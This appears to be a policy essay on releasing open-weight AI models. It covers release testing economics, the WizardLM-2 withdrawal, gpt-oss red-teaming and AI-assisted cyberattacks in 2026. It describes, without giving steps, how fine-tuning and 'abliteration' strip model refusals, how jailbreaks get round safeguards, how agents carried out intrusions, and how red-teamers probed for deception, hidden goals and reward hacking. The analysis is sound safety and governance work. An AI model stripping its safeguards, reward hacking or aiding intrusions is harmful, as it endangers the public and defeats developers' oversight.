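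The investigation focused on Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, maker of the Cursor coding tool. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Anysphere is the clearest example of why some customers can't use a closed model instead. It built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi and advertised performance close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. A company that wants to build its own model this way needs the weights, or at least a hosted service that allows extensive fine-tuning.

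The chairmen want Congress to support American open models, and three companies are a small sample. They also acknowledge that much of the use is hard to track. Still, their finding that replacing a model can take months of work is plausible, so a developer can lose some business customers for a long time if those customers build on another model first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* describes a slower effect, in which cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and their use produces data that helps improve later models. A three-week delay hardly affects that process, but a permanent American withdrawal from open models might.

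Most of the competition for downloads is among models too small to be near a danger threshold. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads, and Alibaba's small Qwen models are the main reason for the Chinese lead in downloads. A developer can compete with small models while keeping one large, worrying model closed.

### Does withholding hand users to less careful developers?

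People who favour releasing a model often argue that withholding it achieves nothing, because users will download a rival model from a less careful developer. The 2026 evidence supports part of this argument. Capable Chinese models are available, American companies use them, and some are easier to misuse. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling did far better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the adversarial part of FORTRESS.

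But the argument treats ordinary users and attackers as one group. A developer withholds a model to keep a dangerous ability from the few people who would misuse it. The developer loses a customer if a hotel company chooses Qwen instead, but that makes nobody more dangerous. Withholding has worked if attackers have to settle for a weaker model. The argument holds only if they can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, which is the question of marginal risk.

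How long closed release offers protection depends on how soon rivals release comparable open models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards agency NIST identified Z.ai's model as the most capable open model at cyberattacks at the time, so closed release seems to have kept that level of ability from downloaders for about five months. Even a delay that short can be very useful, because at the repair rate in the earlier staged-release example, only about 3% of the flaws would be left by then.

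Against a capable attacker, who can remove an open model's safeguards, a developer's care matters mainly in what it chooses to publish. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, but OpenAI's staff also removed nearly all the refusals from gpt-oss. Z.ai gave its GLM-5.3 model to trusted partners first, and Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither step makes those models safe, but at least some of the developers who would gain the users show concern about the risk.

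One company's restraint may make others more careful. DeepSeek's tiers depend on what others have published, so if its policy is in force and an American company withholds a strong model, DeepSeek's next model is more likely to need the stricter checks. Rivals sometimes slow down too. 刘, a reporter at the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, writes that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January 2027.

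The argument is more persuasive against giving up open releases altogether. If every cautious developer did that, businesses would build on the open models that remained, and the least cautious developers would set the standards for open release. Meta's choice to publish Muse Spark Open while keeping Muse Wonder closed is a reasonable response, provided the open model is good enough to attract users.

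Users lose most from closed release when the withheld model is far better than anything they can download, which is usually also when closed release protects the public most. Constantin reported that in September 2026 Alexandr Wang called Muse Spark 1.3 better than any current Chinese model. If he was right, publishing its weights would have given researchers and businesses much more than Muse Spark Open did, but it would also have given attackers more.

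### A worked decision

A numerical example shows when three weeks of testing is worth the cost. The figures are invented. Publishing the weights brings benefits worth 100, whether or not the model is hazardous. If it is hazardous, publishing also causes harm of 1,000. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance of this. If it publishes now, the expected value is

$$100 - 0.05\times1000 = 50.$$

The developer can instead spend three weeks on a test, losing 2 a week. The test catches 80% of hazardous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the developer publishes it. If it fails, the developer either cancels the release, for a value of 0, or offers the model as a service, for a value of 60.

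| What happens | Probability | Adds, if it cancels failed models | Adds, if it hosts failed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model passes | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Safe model fails | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Hazardous model fails | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Hazardous model passes | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | −9 | −9 |
| Three weeks of delay | Certain | −6 | −6 |
| **Total** | | **70.5** | **78.6** |

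The −9 comes from a 1% chance of a net loss of 900, which is the harm of 1,000 minus the benefit of 100. Testing first is clearly better than publishing now in both cases.

If the chance of a hazard is only 1%, publishing now becomes the better choice. It is worth 90, while testing first is worth 81.3, or 87.7 with hosting. Without hosting, the test prevents an expected loss of 7.2, but wrongly stopping safe models loses 9.9 and the delay loses another 6. Even a free and instant test would then be a mistake, because its false alarms would lose more than it saved.

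For any chance $p$ of a hazard, the three values are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{publish now} &= 100-1000p,\\
\text{test, then cancel if it fails} &= 84-270p,\\
\text{test, then host if it fails} &= 90-228p.
\end{aligned}$$

Testing becomes worthwhile at about 2.2% without hosting and 1.3% with it. Above about 13%, the developer should host the model without testing it, because hosting is worth 60 and passing the test would no longer be enough to justify publishing. This assumes that hosting causes no harm, which is optimistic for a hazardous model.

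The weekly cost of delay, which executives are likely to argue about most, matters less than the chance and size of the harm. If the chance of harm is 5%, testing without hosting would be worthwhile even if it took 13 weeks. The test would need to catch only slightly more than a third of hazardous models. If the chance is 1%, publishing now stops being the best choice when the harm is above about 1,290 with hosting, or about 2,090 without it. Few developers could estimate the harm precisely enough to know whether it was above or below those figures.

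A developer that thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 5% can use the average, 3%. Publishing now is then worth 70, and testing is worth 75.9 or 83.2. When a model is near a danger threshold, the developer already has some reason to think the chance is higher than usual, which strengthens the case for testing.

If models have a 5% chance of being hazardous before testing, about 70% of those that fail the test are false alarms, meaning they are safe. If the chance is 1%, about 93% are. One failure is therefore a good reason to keep the weights closed and test again, but usually not to cancel the release permanently.

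### Who pays

The example adds up everybody's gains and losses. A developer deciding for itself counts only its own.

| Cost | In a three-week delay | In permanent closed release | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost users | Mostly postponed | Those who need their own copy leave | The developer and those users |
| Lost research and safety work | Small | Large if no similar model is open | Outside researchers, and people who rely on their findings |
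| Testing | Staff and chips | The same, plus protecting the service | The developer |
| Reputation | Small unless delays repeat | Depends on what the developer promised | The developer |
| Remaining risk of misuse | Lower if the test finds a hazard | Lower still, though attackers can misuse a service | The public |

Suppose the developer receives only 40 of the 100 in benefits, because most of the value of free weights goes to the people who use them. It would pay for only 100 of the 1,000 in harm, through lawsuits and lost trust, but it pays the whole cost of the delay. At a 5% chance of hazard, its own sums are

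$$\begin{aligned}
\text{publish now} &= 40-0.05\times100=35,\\
\text{test, then cancel if it fails} &= 0.855\times40-0.01\times60-6=27.6.
\end{aligned}$$

The developer gains more by publishing now than by testing first, even though testing would be better for society. Current legal penalties do little to change this. California can seek up to \$1 million for a violation of SB 53, which is less than a third of the estimated cost of renting the chips that trained gpt-oss-120b.

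A developer may also keep a safe model closed because doing so is more profitable. If selling access were worth 50 to this developer, it would host the model rather than publish the weights and get 40, even if it were certain the weights were harmless. Society would then get 60 instead of 100. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

Some of what a developer gains from publishing comes at its competitors' expense. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from court evidence, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. That would have helped OpenAI but might have left users with fewer models to choose from. A developer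 that counts such gains in the value of a release will overestimate what the public loses when it waits.

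## What happens after weights are published

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published the open-weight model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because the team had skipped a required safety test. People who had already downloaded the files put them back online. A developer in that position can still retest its model and help others prepare for misuse, but it depends on outsiders for most of what it learns about how people use the weights.

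### WizardLM-2

The WizardLM-2 team had "accidentally missed" its toxicity testing, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft's policies required an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before anyone published it. An employee quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* said the board tests whether a model will, for example, create violent or disturbing content. WizardLM-2 had missed this testing rather than failed it, and the testing had little to do with weapons or hacking.

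The team was evidently able to upload the files without the board's approval, so the rule requiring approval worked only if everyone remembered it. A company can fix this by letting only the board release files from the account it uses to publish models.

Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face, but copies soon reappeared on both. OctoAI, a hosting company, kept offering the larger version under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and ran its own toxicity test, described in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Just over five weeks after the withdrawal, someone published an "abliterated" copy of the 7-billion-parameter version, meaning that its weights had been edited to suppress the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse. Featherless, another host, lists it as *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024). That copy carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permission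 irrevocably. If Microsoft used the same licence for the original, it had little legal basis for asking people to delete their copies.

The mistake probably did little harm, because the larger WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, which anyone could already download. But Microsoft would have had no better chance of recovering a model that was near a biological threshold.

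### What a developer can still do

A developer can't see what people do with a model on their own machines, but it can count downloads, read security companies' reports and search public sites for altered versions. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Anyone can find them by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated". Removing safeguards is therefore routine, but the count doesn't measure how many users meant harm, and it leaves out copies altered in private.

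The developer can also keep testing. Whenever better tools appear, it can rerun the old tests on the version that its own staff made as dangerous as they could. Suppose the developer allowed 8 points for later gains and finds after a year that the score has risen by 11. The model in the earlier example scored 45, and adding 6 points for error and 8 for later gains brought the total to 59, just under the limit of 60. With 11 points for later gains, the total is 62, which is over the limit. Retesting can't protect anyone from the model already published, but it could change the decision about the next one.

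If a retest turns up a new danger, the developer should tell the people who can act on it. For cyberattacks, the developer should privately tell software makers about the flaws the model found and give them time to release fixes before announcing what the model can do. Doing this before release would be better, because afterwards an attacker may be using the model to look for the same flaws.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that developers can test and improve guardrails between releases, and questions whether a model with dangerous abilities and weak guardrails should be released at all. But fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so better refusals are a poor reason to relax the limit on what the next model can do.

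### gpt-oss after its release

On the day OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights, it also opened a \$500,000 red-teaming challenge on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), participants had three weeks, until 26 August 2025, to submit up to five problems each, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. A panel from several labs, including OpenAI, would score the problems on how severe, widespread and new they were. OpenAI planned to name the winners on 15 September and hold a workshop in October.

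OpenAI had decided to publish based on its estimate that gpt-oss-120b was below the High level in biology and cyberattack. The challenge could reveal a lot about gpt-oss, but it was badly suited to checking that estimate. It covered only gpt-oss-20b, while OpenAI had done its malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b. The suggested topics included deception, sabotage, hidden goals and *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. A participant could therefore have won with an important discovery that had no bearing on OpenAI's estimate.

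Jailbreaks of the published models don't contradict the estimate. OpenAI had already removed nearly all the refusals before it measured what the model could do, so a new way around them doesn't give an attacker any capability that the tests missed. A jailbreak does show that the refusals are weak, which matters to a company that relies on them in a product built on gpt-oss.

Somebody would have to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High capability to contradict OpenAI's conclusion. A smaller improvement on OpenAI's scores would show that the company had underestimated the worst case, though its conclusion might still be right. In its model card, OpenAI describes the cyber scores as probable lower bounds. That description is more accurate than the one Eric Wallace, who led the work, gave when he announced it as an attempt to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do.

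More than 100 million downloads without a known catastrophe would be somewhat reassuring, but they would be little evidence of whether the estimate was right. Few people have the skill, money and intent of the attacker OpenAI imagined, and one who succeeded would have good reason to hide it.

### Open models in the cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about software designed for authorised security testing that lets a model plan and carry out an intrusion with little human direction. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers pair this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API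 resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to hosted models, so some of the attacks involve closed models, but the quotation doesn't indicate how many.

According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the main tool in these attacks is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but they did make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks are noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

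The security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, an analyst there, told Johnson that some of these groups get good results from older open models such as DeepSeek's, because the safeguards are easy to overcome and an attacker whose request fails can start a new session. In one case, the attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and simply asked the model to find a way in. The model took 90 minutes to find and exploit an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database.

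British officials had expected roughly this. The NCSC's earlier assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, called it almost certain that most groups outside the most capable tier would focus on using or adapting commercial and open models.

The CrowdStrike account is good evidence that a published model can become more useful to attackers while its weights stay the same. The software around an older model can manage its memory, give it context and control when a human is brought in to help. OpenAI had blamed most of gpt-oss's failures in hacking tests on poor use of time and tools, and such software can reduce weaknesses of that kind. The attacks were far less severe than the harms OpenAI's framework covers, so they don't show that gpt-oss has passed the framework's High threshold. But they are a good reason to rerun its cyber tests with a current attack framework.

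Many organisations evidently either have no alarms to catch failed attempts or don't respond when an alarm goes off, which makes it less reassuring that gpt-oss needed an estimated 367 attempts at hard challenges.

### Attacks that use an open model and attacks that need one

An attack that used an open model might have happened without it. The attacker could have bought resold access to a hosted model or done the work by hand. Underground markets also sell jailbroken models and AI hacking services, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). An open model made an attack possible only if the attacker would have failed, or wouldn't have tried, without it.

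Suppose investigators find 100 attacks that used open models. They judge that, without open models, 50 of the attackers would have used a hosted model and 30 would have done the work themselves. Open models as a group then made 20 attacks possible. If 18 of those 20 attackers could have used an older open model, the newest release made only two attacks possible. A government setting policy for all open models should consider the total of 20, while a developer deciding whether to publish one more model should consider the two that release would add, remembering that small increases from many releases can add up to a large one.

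Judging attacks one at a time can also hide a large effect. Suppose a skilled intruder needs two eight-hour days for each target, and so gets through five in two working weeks. An agent that took 90 minutes per target, as in the Argentine case, could get through

$$\frac{14\times24}{1.5}=224$$

in the same fortnight if it ran day and night. The intruder could have attacked any one of the 224 without AI, so it would be true that the agent provided no new capability. But the intruder could not have attacked more than five of them. The NCSC's finding is therefore compatible with a great deal of added harm. Developers' rules should cover this case explicitly. An open model that mainly saves labour would not "uniquely enable" an attack in Meta's sense, though it might well "substantially contribute" to one.

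Investigators can partly test whether an attack depended on a newly released model. They can rebuild the victim's system and repeat the attack using the same framework and the best open model from before the release. If the older model succeeds as often and as cheaply, the newer one probably wasn't necessary. Loui's examples suggest this would often be the result, since those attackers were already using older models.

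The link to open weights is clearer for child sexual abuse images. Casper reports that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where others have few opportunities to moderate what they make. A hosted service with working filters would be a poor substitute. For this kind of misuse, how a model is released matters more than whether it is the most capable one available.

### Lambert's reassessment

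Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that fears about them were exaggerated. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, but little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. He expected more incidents as existing trends sped up, but not a sudden jump in risk.

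Then, in what some people called Black October, a run of critical flaws was disclosed in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software. He thought the word still suited people who, like him, had expected difficulties, but understated the problem for everyone else. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting disaster.

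His best example is an experiment in which staff at the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. That is a serious ability for a model that anyone can download. But as Lambert points out, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, and finding the flaw is only one of several steps.

A month of apparent calm was weak evidence, though. On 3 November, British officials were still describing a surge in newly found flaws without a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that attacks had been rising since September. Both statements can be true, since attacks may have risen less than discoveries, but they suggest that public information lags events by weeks or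 months. By Lambert's dates, GLM-5.3's weights were out by about mid-September, roughly when the rise began. The timing alone is little evidence that the release contributed to the rise, particularly when attackers were succeeding with older models.

Lambert's claim about April has another weakness. If GLM-5.3 did limited damage, one reason may be that defenders had used closed models to find and fix flaws during the five months or so since Mythos was announced. Its release therefore can't show what would have happened if everyone had received that ability in April. The evidence so far is equally consistent with Lambert's view that open models speed up an existing problem and with the view that the delay helped.

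### A forecast of how a major attack would happen

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two fictional scenarios.

Stephen Casper, one of the paper's four authors, explained its central forecast in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). A major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage. Casper expects that a very large one would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

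The forecast is plausible, but it covers most of the ways such an attack could happen. The main exception is an attacker who gets past good safeguards on a closed model. If the forecast came true, it would support the general idea that safeguards matter, but it wouldn't settle whether open release is the greater danger. To settle that, investigators would have to find out which kind of model the attackers used and whether they could have succeeded with the other kind. The forecast is also limited to terrorism, so a gang's use of an open model to steal \$2 billion would not count, and nor would the intrusions the NCSC described, unless the motive was terrorism.

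The forecast is useful mainly because it lets developers consider in advance which decisions they would regret. If investigators traced an attack to a model released last year, they would want the test results, the reasons for publishing and the names of those who approved the release. A developer that can't produce these for its current models has a gap in its records to fix now.

### Reconsidering a withheld model

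A developer that has withheld a model should reassess it on a set date, or sooner if something relevant changes. It can't rely on the old test results, because new attack software may have made the same weights more dangerous. It should repeat the worst-case tests with current tools, then decide whether any of the following changes is large enough to justify publishing.

| What has changed | What the developer should show | Who should check |
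|---|---|---|
| Defences | The attack that caused the hold now usually fails | The defenders concerned, using the model themselves |
| Other open models | The candidate would add nothing important for attackers in the area of concern, including through lower cost or easier fine-tuning | A public testing centre such as CAISI in the US |
| The weights | The danger stays low after new attempts to restore it | An outside team that can fine-tune the weights |
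| The evidence | The earlier result was wrong, and why | Someone who ran neither test |

Defences against cyberattack can improve enough within months. Testers can run the candidate model on current versions of important software and count the serious flaws it still finds. They should also test systems that organisations are slow to update, because a fix protects only those who install it, and the autumn attacks succeeded mostly against known weaknesses.

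Defences against biological attack have much further to go. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly with bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of these deaths come from an extra chance, of somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. An extra 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 from such pandemics alone would require about 0.33%. The estimate is very uncertain, but even if new defences prevented 90% of those deaths, 10,000 a year would remain, which few benefits of publishing one model could outweigh.

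*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes some of the defences that would have to improve, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA and surveillance for new pathogens. It also reviews a way of locking the weights of genomic models so that ordinary fine-tuning is less effective at restoring restricted knowledge of viruses. Attackers who understood the lock still recovered some of that knowledge. A developer could use such a lock as an extra safeguard, but shouldn't treat it as a reason to publish a dangerous model.

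A rival's release is the easiest change to cite as a reason for publishing withheld weights, but its importance is easy to overstate. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, a model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. The comparison has to cover the ability that led the developer to withhold its model. If that ability was finding new flaws, Kimi's overall closeness to the leading models would have been no reason to publish. A model above a fixed ceiling needs even stricter treatment, because otherwise each release would help justify the next.

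Repeated reviews carry a risk of their own. Suppose a test wrongly passes 20% of hazardous models, as in the earlier cost example. If a developer tests a hazardous model five times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1-0.8^5\approx0.67.$$

A developer that keeps testing until it gets the answer it wants will often get it, though less often than if the tests' errors were independent, because real errors are partly shared between tests. A single pass shouldn't cancel earlier failures. Before running a new test, the developer should write down what has changed, and the reviewers should see every previous result.

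The team that wants to release the model shouldn't decide whether the conditions are met. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. It recommends that governments gain the power to verify and enforce developers' commitments. Until governments have that power, a developer can let outside testers fine-tune the weights on its own machines, give them more time than OpenAI gave METR, and give up any right to edit their findings. A body that can refuse release, such as OpenAI's board committee or DeepSeek's ethics committee, should then decide and publish its reasons, even if it keeps the model closed.
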